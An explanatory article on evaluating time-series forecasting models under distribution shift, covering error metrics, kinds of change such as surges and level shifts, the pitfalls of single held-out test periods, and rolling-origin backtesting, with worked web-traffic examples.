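# Evaluating time-series forecasting models under distribution shift: surges, seasonal changes and rolling-origin backtests

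## Forecasts, their errors and how a series can change

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as hourly electricity demand, daily sales or five-minute car counts from a road sensor. Time-series forecasting means predicting later values from earlier ones, sometimes using other information such as the calendar or the weather. Utilities, retailers and road authorities act on these predictions, and they choose among forecasting models by testing them on past data. The tests are a good guide only to the extent that the past data resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. A distribution shift occurs when the process that generated a model's training data differs from the one that generates the data it has to forecast.

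The operator of a web service may need to forecast the number of requests it will receive in each hour of the next day. Pages fail to load if there are too few servers, and the company pays for idle machines if there are too many. This kind of traffic falls at night and usually at weekends. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) publicly released real traffic records from the payment platform Alipay in *QUITOBENCH*, with hourly series that run for 21 months.

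### The parts of a forecast

The number of requests in hour $t$ is $y_t$. The forecast origin is the last hour whose data the model may use, and the horizon is the number of steps the forecast extends past the origin. The context window is the recent stretch of the series that the model reads. Xue and colleagues tried context windows of 96, 576 and 1,024 steps with horizons of 48, 288 and 512. For hourly data, that means reading between four days and about six weeks of history to forecast between two days and about three weeks. Neural networks trained from scratch on the Alipay data did best with a 96-step window, while large models pretrained on other data did best from 576 steps upwards.

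A point forecast gives one number for each future hour, say 51 thousand requests at 10:00. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every value that hour might take, and most current models output it as quantiles. The outcome should stay below the 0.9 quantile nine times in ten. Operators often care more about this quantile than about the median, since capacity set at the median runs short half the time.

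### Measuring the error

Suppose the origin is the 09:00 hour on a Tuesday, when 48 thousand requests arrived, and the horizon is four hours. All counts are in thousands.

| Hour | Actual | Model | Persistence | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 52 | 51 | 48 | 50 |
| 11:00 | 55 | 56 | 48 | 54 |
| 12:00 | 60 | 58 | 48 | 56 |
| 13:00 | 57 | 56 | 48 | 58 |

The last two columns are baselines, simple forecasts that any model should beat. Persistence repeats the last observed value, so $\hat y_{t+h} = y_t$ for every step $h$. Seasonal naive repeats the last full cycle of length $m$, so $\hat y_{t+h} = y_{t+h-m}$ for $h \le m$. Here $m = 24$, and the forecast for each hour is Monday's count for the same hour.

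Persistence and seasonal naive are both serious baselines. If a series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, persistence is the best possible forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that any method that appears to beat it on such a series has done so by chance. According to the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, seasonal naive is the best possible forecast when each value equals the one a cycle earlier plus noise. On the Alipay traffic, seasonal naive had a slightly lower average error than exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent observations more weight, but both had much higher errors than the neural models.

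With $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$ for the error in hour $t$ and $n$ for the number of forecasts, the two commonest measures are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}$$

The model in the table misses by 1, 1, 2 and 1 thousand requests, so its MAE is 1.25 thousand and its RMSE is 1.32 thousand. The MAE is 2 thousand for seasonal naive and 8 thousand for persistence.

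As Hewamalage and colleagues explain, forecasting the median minimises absolute error, while forecasting the mean minimises squared error. If a certain hour brings 50 thousand requests in nine weeks out of ten and 150 thousand in the tenth, the median is 50 thousand and the mean is 60 thousand. A model tuned to MAE will therefore forecast 50 thousand every week and miss the busy one, while a model tuned to RMSE will forecast 60 thousand, which is not the actual number in any week.

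To compare errors across series of different sizes, Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error. It divides the MAE by the average error that a naive forecast made on the $T$ points of the training data:

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

The baseline is one-step-ahead persistence when $m = 1$ and the daily seasonal naive when $m = 24$. If the seasonal naive missed by 2.5 thousand on average over the service's training data, the model's MASE is 1.25 / 2.5 = 0.5. Hyndman and Koehler rejected dividing each hour's error by the baseline's error in that hour. The baseline's error is close to zero whenever Monday's count nearly matches Tuesday's, so the ratio has an undefined mean and infinite variance.

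MASE also has weaknesses. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a forecast many steps ahead can score well above 1 merely because MASE compares it with one-step persistence, which is easier. The persistence error that MASE divides by also stays fixed at its training value. If traffic and the model's errors both double after training, MASE doubles too, although the errors are no larger as a share of the traffic.

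Skill compares a model with a baseline on the same test hours. It is 1 minus the ratio of the two errors, so the model in the table has a skill of 1 − 1.25/2 = 0.375 against seasonal naive and 0.84 against persistence. A skill figure therefore means little until one knows the baseline. For a benchmark with many tasks, *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) gives the usual formula, which takes the geometric mean of the error ratios over $N$ tasks:

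$$\mathrm{Skill} = 1 - \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E_i^{\text{model}}}{E_i^{\text{baseline}}}\right)^{1/N}$$

A model whose error is half the baseline's on one task and an eighth higher than the baseline's on another has error ratios of 0.5 and 1.125. Their geometric mean is 0.75, so the model's skill is 0.25. Because the ratios are multiplied, a near-perfect result on a single task can outweigh poor results on many others.

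If a link on a popular news site brought 160 thousand requests at noon instead of 60 thousand, and the rest of the table stayed the same, the model's MAE would rise from 1.25 to 26.25 and that of seasonal naive from 2 to 27. The skill would fall from 0.375 to 0.03, even though the other three hours did not change. This average reflects the surge almost entirely, while an average over an otherwise quiet year would hide it, so rare events need separate scores.

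Coverage checks the predictive distribution by measuring the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's stated interval. The range between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles should contain 80% of outcomes; if it contains 142 out of 200, coverage is 71% and the model is overconfident. Coverage can be correct overall even when the interval misses every surge. If 10 of the 200 hours are surges that all fall outside the interval, and 160 of the 190 ordinary hours fall inside it, coverage is exactly 80%. Coverage also doesn't penalise width, so an interval from zero to a billion requests would score 100%. The pinball loss, which many models minimise in training, does penalise width. For the 0.9 quantile, it is 0.9 times the gap between outcome and forecast when the outcome is above the forecast, and 0.1 times the gap when it is below. If the forecast quantile is 60, an outcome of 70 gives a loss of 9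 and an outcome of 50 gives a loss of 1.

### Time-series foundation models

Classical methods such as ARIMA learn from the history of a single series, and deep-learning models such as PatchTST are usually trained from scratch on each dataset (Mistral, *Introducing Timestral*, 2026). A time-series foundation model is a forecaster pretrained on a large collection of series. It can forecast a new series zero-shot, meaning from its context window alone, without any change to its parameters. Current models include Google's TimesFM-3, Mistral's Timestral, the ci-proto family, Amazon's Chronos-2, Datadog's Toto-2.0, NXAI's TiRex-2, IBM's Granite PatchTST-FM-r2, Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 and The Forecasting Company's t0 models. TimesFM-3 has 330 million parameters, and Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that it was trained on more than a trillion time points. The lead changes quickly on fev-bench,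 a public set of 100 forecasting tasks, where TimesFM-3 ranked first in August 2026, Timestral in October and ci-proto in November. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) put the skill of TimesFM-3 on that benchmark at 48.7% relative to seasonal naive.

How such a model arrives at its forecast bears on how it will cope with change. The technical report *Timestral* (2026) describes the ideal forecast as a weighted average over every process $f$ that could have produced the observed history:

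$$p(y_{t+1:t+H} \mid y_{1:t}) = \int p(y_{t+1:t+H} \mid y_{1:t}, f)\; p(f \mid y_{1:t})\, df$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the history up to the origin and $H$ is the horizon. The weights $p(f \mid y_{1:t})$ depend on how well each process fits the history and how common such processes were in the pretraining data. If few series in those data jump, the model gives jumps little weight and its intervals are too narrow. If too many of the series are erratic, its intervals are too wide, even for a perfectly regular service.

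### Four kinds of change

Strictly, a series is stationary when any stretch of it has the same distribution wherever in time one takes it. Web traffic never passes that test, because four in the morning differs from noon. What matters for a forecaster is which part of the series has changed. A rough decomposition helps:

$$y_t = \ell_t + s_t + u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\ell_t$ is the level, $s_t$ the seasonal pattern, $u_t$ a temporary disturbance and $\varepsilon_t$ noise.

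A surge, or spike, is a short, large rise in $u_t$, after which the series returns towards its usual pattern. The noon link caused one on Tuesday. The seasonal naive forecast is 100 thousand requests too low that day, and on Wednesday it is 100 thousand too high because it copies Tuesday's surge.

A level shift is a lasting change in $\ell_t$. If a large customer joins and adds 20 thousand requests to every hour from then on, the seasonal naive forecast is 20 thousand too low for one day and then recovers. A forecaster that averages a three-week context window adapts far more slowly. A day after the shift, only 24 of its 504 hours are at the new level, so its average has risen by less than one thousand.

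A temporary surge and a lasting rise look the same in their first hour. A count of 80 where 60 was normal could come from a surge that will pass or a customer who will stay. A persistence forecast is nearly right if the rise lasts and badly wrong if it does not, and the reverse is true of a seasonal naive forecast. A predictive distribution that reflects this uncertainty has two peaks, and a point forecast between them matches neither outcome.

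A change of regime is a move to a different state of the process, with its own typical level, variability or pattern. Road traffic moves between free flow and congestion. The web service might enter a state in which its database responds slowly and users' apps keep resending failed requests, so that counts swing widely from hour to hour. The average need not move at all. If the noise is normally distributed and its standard deviation triples, an 80% interval calibrated in the calm state covers only about 33% of outcomes. MAE rises too, but it would not show that the stated uncertainty had become wrong. (Xue and colleagues also sort their data into "regimes", but theirs are types of series, defined by the strength of trend and seasonality and by how regular the signal is.)

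The seasonal pattern $s_t$ can change. After the service opens in another time zone, its busiest hour may move from 11:00 to 20:00 while the daily total stays the same. A chart of daily totals would not show this change, but hourly forecasts that still follow the old pattern would be wrong all day.

### Ordinary seasons and changed ones

Few pupils use a homework-help service in August. The fall in use may be steep, but it is ordinary seasonality, and anyone with a few years of records can predict it from the calendar. The simplest baselines can still miss seasonal patterns. On a Monday morning, the daily seasonal naive forecast copies Sunday's values, and only a version with a weekly cycle ($m = 168$) copies the previous Monday's. The weekly version still misses the August fall because it has no yearly cycle.

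Data from January to June don't include the summer lull, so August is a distribution shift for a model fitted on them, even though the service is behaving as it always has. More history would fix this. Context windows limit foundation models in the same way. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* lists the context limits of several current models as released, from 2,048 steps for TiRex-2 to 32,768 for the largest Timestral. With hourly data those are 85 days and about 3.7 years, so TiRex-2 cannot use last August's data to forecast this August. A model with a longer window may still not use all the data in it. The same paper removed the limits and tested whether models could forecast a scheduled power outage in minute-by-minute household electricity data from a single earlier outage. TiRex-2 reproduced the outage only when the earlier one was within a few thousand steps. The largest ci-proto model,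 after extra training on long histories, did so when the earlier outage was two million steps back, or 3.8 years.

More history does not help when the seasonal pattern has changed. Suppose the homework service expands to Australia, where August is term time. August becomes busier, and a model trained on five years of quiet Augusts will forecast too low, with more confidence than a model trained on one. Comparing this August with the last, after adjusting for overall growth, reveals the change, but only once some of August has passed.

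### Changed inputs and changed dependence

Let $x$ be the model's input at the origin and $y$ the values that follow. Their joint probability is $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change.

When only $p(x)$ changes, the inputs are unfamiliar but the future still depends on the past in the same way. For example, if afternoon traffic has always been 1.2 times morning traffic, and growth pushes morning traffic from 50 thousand to 90 thousand, higher than anything in the training data, a model that learned the ratio will still correctly forecast 108 thousand for the afternoon. Many models fail in this situation anyway. Hewamalage and colleagues show that machine-learning models fitted to the raw values of a steadily rising series could hardly predict beyond the range of their training data. Forecasting the differences between successive values instead is simple, works with any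 model, and largely removes this problem.

When $p(y \mid x)$ changes, the inputs can still look normal. For example, suppose a company moves some afternoon work to a different system. Mornings still bring 50 thousand requests, but afternoon requests are now 0.7 times the morning count. Input checks cannot detect this change, which shows up only in the forecast errors after the first bad afternoon. But an unfamiliar input can be detected at the forecast origin, before anyone acts on the forecast.

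The kind of change depends partly on the model's inputs. For a model that reads only past counts, a Friday sale breaks the usual relationship between morning and afternoon counts. If the model also receives the sale dates, and its history includes a few earlier sales, the same Friday is just a different value of $x$ whose effect appears in the history. TimesFM-3, Timestral and Chronos-2 all accept inputs of this kind, such as planned promotions and holidays. In Jain and Sen's ice-cream example, TimesFM-3 uses the promotion calendar to forecast a rise in sales of about 20% on each promotion day, while a model limited to past sales continues the ordinary weekly pattern. Unplanned surges can't be supplied as inputs in this way because their dates aren't known in advance.

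## Why one held-out period can mislead

The simplest way to test a forecaster is a static split. The analyst trains the model once on the earlier data, forecasts one later period held out from training, and reports the average error. Most forecasting competitions work this way. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, compared seventeen competitions held between 1982 and 2020, and thirteen scored every entry on a single round of forecasts.

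A score from one held-out period fairly measures how the models performed in that period. It can mislead an analyst who uses it to choose a model for other periods, which is nearly always its purpose.

### A year with three disturbed months

The numbers in this example are invented. The operator of the web service has two models, A and B, and a year of errors for both, measured in thousands of requests. Surges and outages disturbed three of the months, and the other nine were ordinary.

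| | Months | Error of A | Error of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary months | 9 | 10 | 12 | A |
| Disturbed months | 3 | 30 | 18 | B |
| Whole year | 12 | 15 | 13.5 | B |

Over the year, A averages (9 × 10 + 3 × 30) / 12 = 15 and B averages (9 × 12 + 3 × 18) / 12 = 13.5, so B is the better choice. But an operator who tests on a single month will pick A in nine months out of twelve. A single month also gives the wrong size for the gap. B's error is 10% lower than A's over the year, but A's is 17% lower in an ordinary month and B's is 40% lower in a disturbed one.

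The right choice depends on how often disturbed months occur. A gains 2 thousand in each ordinary month and loses 12 thousand in each disturbed one, so the two models break even when the share $p$ of disturbed months satisfies $2(1-p) = 12p$, or $p = 1/7$. We can learn almost nothing about $p$ from one month of data, and little even from a year. If the long-run share were one in ten, A would be the better model, but about one year in nine would contain three or more disturbed months by chance.

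A longer test period helps, but how much depends on how the disturbed months are spread across the year. If they are March, July and November, B wins in eight of the ten possible three-month test periods within the year. If they are June, July and August, B wins in only five.

The table's two rows are more useful than their average because an operator who expects a different share of disturbed months can reweight them. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers in long-term forecasting report the conditions under which a model succeeds or fails, not only its rank.

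A single hour can decide the result of a four-week test. Suppose A's error is 100 requests smaller than B's in 671 of the 672 hours, a total advantage of about 67,000 requests. In the remaining hour an unannounced surge arrives and B's error is 80,000 requests smaller than A's, so B wins the test. B may be better at surges, or it may have happened to forecast high that day, and one surge is not enough to tell which. If surges arrive at random an average of three times a year, 79% of four-week periods contain none and 18% contain exactly one.

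A single test window of real data is also a weak guide. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) ranked candidate "views" of the same history for Chronos-2 by their accuracy on past data, then compared that ranking with the ranking based on actual outcomes. The median rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.63 over all the windows of a task but 0.25 for a single forecast window. On the live benchmark *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), the leading model changed between weekly snapshots.

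### Part of a seasonal cycle

The held-out period is usually the most recent data, so the time of year it covers depends on when the analyst runs the test. A homework-help service that tests its models in August, for example, will choose the model that best forecasts a quiet month.

The M5 competition of 2020, in which teams forecast daily sales at ten US Walmart stores, had the same weakness. Its final test covered the four weeks ending on 19 June 2016, so it included neither Thanksgiving nor Christmas. Makridakis and colleagues, two of whom had organised M5, call the single test window a drawback. For seasonal series, they recommend spreading test periods across the calendar, if possible over one or more complete years. In *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000), Tashman had already recommended multiple test periods for individual series.

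With a static split, holding out a full year can leave too little data for training. For example, holding out twelve of the 21 months of Alipay traffic leaves nine, so the training data doesn't cover a complete yearly cycle.

### How many observations a test period contains

A 30-day month of hourly forecasts yields 720 errors, but they provide less information than 720 independent errors would. A model that forecast too low at 14:00 probably did so again at 15:00, so the second error adds little.

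To compare two models, the analyst looks at the loss differential, the difference between their errors on the same forecast: $d_t = |e_t^A| - |e_t^B|$. Suppose every $d_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between two values $k$ hours apart is $\rho_k$. The variance of the mean is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of hours, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ pairings of an hour with itself and $2(n-k)$ pairings of hours $k$ apart, which gives

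$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the values are independent. Otherwise, the mean is only as precise as the mean of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent values, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ divided by the bracket. The formula applies to any sequence of correlated measurements. For example, *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) uses it for simulations of fluid flow.

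In the simplest case the correlation shrinks by the same factor $r$ with each hour, so that $\rho_k = r^k$. When $n$ is large, the sum approaches $r/(1-r)$ and the bracket becomes $1 + 2r/(1-r) = (1+r)/(1-r)$. Hence

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the 720 hours are worth 720 × 0.1 / 1.9, or about 38 independent observations.

Suppose model A's error is lower by 0.1 thousand requests on average, and the hourly differentials have a standard deviation of 1 thousand. An analyst who treats the 720 hours as independent computes a standard error of 1/√720 = 0.037 thousand, so A's lead is 2.7 standard errors and appears statistically significant. With 38 effective observations, the standard error is 0.16 thousand and the lead is only 0.6 standard errors, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

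Measuring more often does not help. Five-minute data would give 8,640 differentials for the same month, but if the correlation fades at the same rate per hour, neighbouring values would have a correlation of 0.991 and the effective number would still be 38. Using one hour per day leaves 30 values, but the effective number falls only to about 26.

Weather forecasters face this problem constantly because weather patterns last for days. *GraphCast* (2022) compares a machine-learning weather model with HRES, the European weather centre ECMWF's main physics-based forecast, on two forecasts a day throughout 2018. For lead times under four days, those 730 forecasts were equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on the variable and the lead time. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used only 61 forecasts but started them six days apart, and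 their errors were practically independent up to 15 days ahead. At 35 days ahead, the 61 forecasts were equivalent to 52 independent ones.

*Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) evaluated 61 forecasts from each of four months, one per season. In July the skill score five days ahead reached 48%, but that month's result was not decisive. Once the test allowed for correlation, the difference between the two models' errors that month had a p-value of 0.16, meaning that equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in six.

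The correction depends on how the differences in loss between the two models are correlated over time. If both models miss a surge by the same amount, the difference for that hour is zero, however large the errors. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) applies the short formula to differences in score between two weather models. That formula is too optimistic for many hourly series, because a model that is weak at noon today is often weak at noon tomorrow, so the correlation rises again at a lag of 24 hours. The full sum includes that rise. Formal significance tests for loss differences build on the same correction.

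Neither formula accounts for conditions that were absent from the held-out period. In the invented year, an ordinary month may contain 38 independent observations, but all of them were made under ordinary conditions.

### Thousands of series on the same dates

Competition organisers have relied on large numbers of series to make up for the short test period. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series, and M5 had 42,840. Averaging over series does reduce the noise peculiar to each one. Makridakis and colleagues note that nobody could realistically win a competition as large as M4 by choosing at random.

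The M5 series all covered the same 28 days, however, and a heatwave or a public holiday affects sales of thousands of products at once. If $N$ series have loss differentials of equal variance and any two have correlation $c$, their average is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)c}$$

independent series. This can never exceed $1/c$. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 42,840 series are worth 20, and a million series would also be worth 20. The M5 series were certainly not independent. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe them as highly correlated, and more than 12,000 of them are totals of the other 30,490, which record single products in single stores.

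The totals are where shared shocks do most damage. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, split the expected squared error of a total into the variances of the product errors $e_i$ and the covariances between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(e_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

The 30,490 series form about 465 million pairs. If every error has variance 1 and every pair a correlation of 0.01, the variances contribute 30,490 to the variance of the total error and the covariances contribute 9.3 million. The leading M5 teams trained their models on the individual product series, which reduces the variances but does not target the covariances. Such a model can be consistently accurate for individual products but erratic on totals.

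The M5 results fit this account. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) ranked the top 50 entries separately on the first and last 14 days of the test. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.14 on the competition's own measure, compared with 0.74 at the product level alone. Some of the disagreement may come from the longer forecast horizon of the later days.

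*Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) deals with the same problem in economic forecasts for many countries, whose errors all moved together in the global financial crisis. How much a benchmark can establish also depends on how many of its series are treated as independent. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) tested whether neighbouring models in the top ten of BOOM, a benchmark of 2,554 series, differ by more than chance. All nine pairs did when each series was treated as independent, but five did when the series were combined into 23 groups by domain.

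A single held-out period is less misleading when the series end on different dates, because a shock then falls inside the test period of only some of them. In their guide to forecast evaluation, Hewamalage and colleagues accept that a single origin may be sufficient for competitions such as M3 and M4, whose series were not aligned in time. However, when dates are misaligned, the training data of one series can include months in which another is under test, so a model trained on all of them may learn the effects of a shared shock before it is tested on them.

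### When the test set becomes training data

A held-out period gives an unbiased estimate of a model's error only while nobody uses it to make decisions about the model. Suppose an analyst tries 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true error of 1,250 requests. If the test month carries as much information as 38 independent observations, and hourly absolute errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 requests, each measured error has a standard error of about 160. When the measurement errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value. The best-scoring version will then appear to have an error of about 950 requests on average, a 24% improvement due entirely to chance. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

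Competitions on the data-science site Kaggle show this. Entrants submit forecasts repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard, and the organisers then score the best entries on unused data. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting to the public test set. In M5, which followed this format, each team could submit up to five entries a day for 90 days, or 450 in total, all scored on the same 28-day validation period. Makridakis and colleagues, who organised M5, warned teams to use the leaderboard to assess methods, not to tune them.

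Tuning even one number can change how methods rank on a test period. The second- and fifth-placed M5 teams multiplied their forecasts by constants that entrants called "magic numbers". Hewamalage and colleagues gave every M5 method the constant that suited it best on the test period, then compared the new ranking with the original. On the competition's measure, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 at the product level but only 0.62 for total sales. If one adds up all sales over the 28 days, the right constant makes any method's forecast of that total perfect. A test is easier to fit by accident when it contains fewer independent observations.

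*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm for reusing held-out data many times without overfitting to them. The algorithm draws on differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the answer. Its guarantees hold for independent draws from a fixed distribution, so they do not carry over directly to an hourly series whose errors are correlated and whose process may change.

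### What a single period is good for

A static split requires training the model only once. If a neural network takes six hours to train, retraining it for each of 52 weekly origins takes 13 days.

A single held-out period also makes it easier to keep test data out of training. When the origin moves forward, data from one test window enter the training set for the next, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that outsiders can rarely verify that the software keeps training and test data separate. With one fixed origin, competition organisers can withhold the test data. An analyst working alone can still leak information by normalising or smoothing the whole series before splitting it, but they only need to check for this at one split.

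Competition organisers have a further reason to prefer one origin. Repeated rounds require more work from entrants, more of them drop out, and latecomers cannot join. The M6 competition used repeated rounds despite these drawbacks. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) describes how entrants made live financial forecasts from twelve origins spaced four weeks apart, each covering four weeks, so the test periods did not overlap. Makridakis and colleagues suggest a less demanding alternative in which entrants submit code and the organisers run it from many origins.

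A single held-out period works best as a last check on a finished model. *TW3Cast* (2026) builds a system that selects among pretrained forecasters. The paper bases every choice on backtests inside the training data, freezes the system, and only then scores it on the official test data of GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard. It acknowledges that this procedure would fail if the regime changed abruptly between the training and test data.

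Such a check can expose a serious fault, but it cannot distinguish between models with similar accuracy. If earlier tests put the web service's forecasting error at 1.25 thousand requests, and the final month is equivalent to 38 observations, any result between about 0.9 and 1.6 thousand is consistent with those tests. A result of 4 thousand indicates a bug, leakage in the earlier tests, or a real change in the traffic. If the operator then changes the model and retests it on the same month, that month becomes part of the tuning data, and the next clean check needs new traffic.

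## How a rolling-origin backtest works

A rolling-origin backtest repeats the forecast from many successive points in time, called origins, using only the data available at each one. The test periods can therefore cover every season and both quiet and disturbed weeks. Switching from a static train-test split to a rolling-origin backtest can change which model performs best.

According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Armstrong and Grohman were among the first to describe the method, in 1972. Tashman (2000) analysed the choices an analyst must make when using it, such as whether to let the training data grow or keep them at a fixed length, and whether to re-estimate the model at each origin. For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling the origin and re-estimating each time. Other names for the method are time-series cross-validation, walk-forward testing and, in research on data streams,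 prequential evaluation.

### The procedure

Suppose the operator of the web service has two years of hourly request counts, 17,520 values, and wants to forecast a week ahead.

1. Choose the first origin. The operator puts it at the end of the first year, so the model trains on 8,760 hours that include every season once.
2. Fit the model to the data up to the origin.
3. Forecast the whole horizon, here the next 168 hours.
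4. Compare the forecasts with the actual counts, and store each error with its origin and its step within the horizon.
5. Move the origin forward by a fixed step, here also 168 hours.
6. Either refit the model with the new week included, or keep its parameters and only supply the new data as input.
7. Repeat from step 3 until less than a full horizon of data remains.

With $N$ observations, a first origin at observation $n_0$, a horizon $H$ and a step $s$, the number of test windows is

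$$W = \left\lfloor \frac{N - n_0 - H}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Here that is 8,592 / 168, or 51 after rounding, plus 1, which makes 52 windows. They cover 8,736 hours, and the last 24 hours of data go unused.

When data are scarce, the analyst may want to use origins less than a full horizon from the end of the series. A guide from the R Project compares this with stopping a full horizon early, using a series of 25 observations and a three-step horizon. Eight origins, from observation 15 to 22, give eight complete forecasts. Moving the eight origins to observations 17 to 24 leaves two more observations for the first fit but cuts the last two forecasts short, giving eight errors at one step ahead, seven at two steps and six at three.

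### The step between origins

If the operator moves the origin by one hour instead of a week, the same year yields 8,593 windows. But neighbouring windows share 167 of their 168 hours, and the test still covers one year.

By the formula for correlated errors, the extra windows add little information. Suppose the loss differential between two models in a given hour is the same whichever origin the forecasts came from, and that the hours are independent. The mean differentials of two windows that start $k$ hours apart then have a correlation of $1 - k/168$, because the windows share $168 - k$ hours. These correlations add up to 83.5, so the bracket in the formula is 1 + 2 × 83.5 = 168, and the 8,593 windows carry as much information as 8,593 / 168, or about 51, independent ones. Real forecasts for the same hour do change somewhat from one origin to the next, so an hourly step gives a little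 more information than a weekly one, but far less than 165 times as much.

A weekly step ties each weekday to one forecast distance. If every origin falls at midnight on Sunday, the first 24 steps are always a Monday and the last 24 always a Sunday. Errors that grow through the week could then be due to the longer distance or to the weekend. This is not a problem if the operator plans once a week on Sunday night, because the backtest then matches how the forecasts will be used. An operator who forecasts every midnight should use a 24-hour step, which gives 359 windows and puts each weekday at every distance from one to seven days ahead.

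### Training window and gap

In an expanding window, the training data always start at the beginning of the series and grow with each origin. In a sliding window, their length stays fixed, and the oldest observations drop out as new ones come in. The choice matters most after a change. For the company that moved some work to another system, the ratio of afternoon to morning traffic fell from 1.2 to 0.7. Thirty days after the move, a model that averages the ratio over an expanding window with a year of data from before the move estimates it at 1.16. With a sliding window of 60 days, the estimate is 0.95. On a morning with 50 thousand requests, the afternoon forecast is 58 thousand with the expanding window and 47.5 thousand with the sliding window, and the actual count is 35 thousand.

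The sliding window adapts faster, but a 60-day window never includes data from the same month a year earlier. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series. They add that the choice hardly affects methods such as exponential smoothing, which give the distant past little weight. Machine-learning models that read a fixed number of past values, they say, may benefit from losing the oldest data. An analyst can also start with an expanding window and let it slide once it is long enough.

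An expanding window also makes errors from different origins harder to compare. In the two-year example, the model trains on 8,760 hours at the first origin and 17,328 at the last. If its error falls over the year, the later weeks may have been easier to forecast, or the model may have benefited from nearly twice as much training data.

Many backtests start the forecast in the hour right after the last training hour, which is often easier than the real task. If complete logs arrive a few hours late and new servers take most of a day to start, the operator needs a forecast that begins a day after the latest usable data. The backtest should leave the same gap. A 24-hour gap reduces the numerator in the formula by 24 and still leaves 52 windows. Hewamalage and colleagues give an example of the same mistake, in which a model forecasts tomorrow using summary statistics of the whole of today. That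 model cannot run before midnight, which is too late for staff who go home at five.

### How often to refit

Tashman distinguished recalibrating a model, or estimating its parameters again, from updating it, or giving the same parameters newer data. For the company above, updating supplies this morning's count but keeps the ratio at 1.2, and only recalibration can lower it.

Refitting at every origin is normal for classical models such as ARIMA, which take little time to fit. For a neural network that trains for six hours, refitting at 8,593 hourly origins would take nearly six years. Machine-learning models are therefore usually refit only occasionally, and foundation models applied zero-shot need no refitting.

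Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured how refitting less often affects forecast accuracy. The study tested ten global models, which learn from all the series in a dataset together, on 28,298 daily sales series from the M5 competition and 15,053 weekly ones from VN1, a 2024 competition on online retail. Each backtest covered a full year with an expanding window and a step of one observation, and the horizon was 28 days for M5 and 13 weeks for VN1. On M5, the schedules ranged from refitting every week to fitting once for the whole year.

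For every model except CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, the refitting schedule hardly affected the point error. Even with a single fit, the error rose by less than 5%, and on VN1 less frequent refitting often reduced it. The schedule affected predictive distributions more. On M5 their error grew steadily with the refitting interval, but by no more than 5–6%. Refitting every month instead of every week often cut computing time by 75%, and fitting only once cut it by about 90%, but for the neural networks on M5 the savings levelled off at around 50%.

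Zanotti also found the best refitting interval for each series:

| | M5 (daily sales) | VN1 (weekly sales) |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecasts | 3–4 weeks | 8–10 weeks |
| Predictive distributions | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These intervals scored best on the test year itself, so they partly reflect chance. More seriously, demand in both datasets was stable, which Zanotti gives as the likely reason old parameters kept working. The results are therefore weak evidence about a service whose traffic pattern changes. A model that learned the ratio of 1.2 and never refits will forecast every afternoon too high after the change.

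A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), added 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition and measured how much the forecast for a given date changes from one origin to the next. This measurement does require overlapping windows, since each date must have several forecasts. Point forecasts were usually steadier when the global models were refitted less often, and their accuracy again fell by less than 5%. But the errors of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which were fitted to each series separately, rose steadily as refits became rarer. A backtest that fits every model only once would therefore put these classical methods at a disadvantage they would not have in use.

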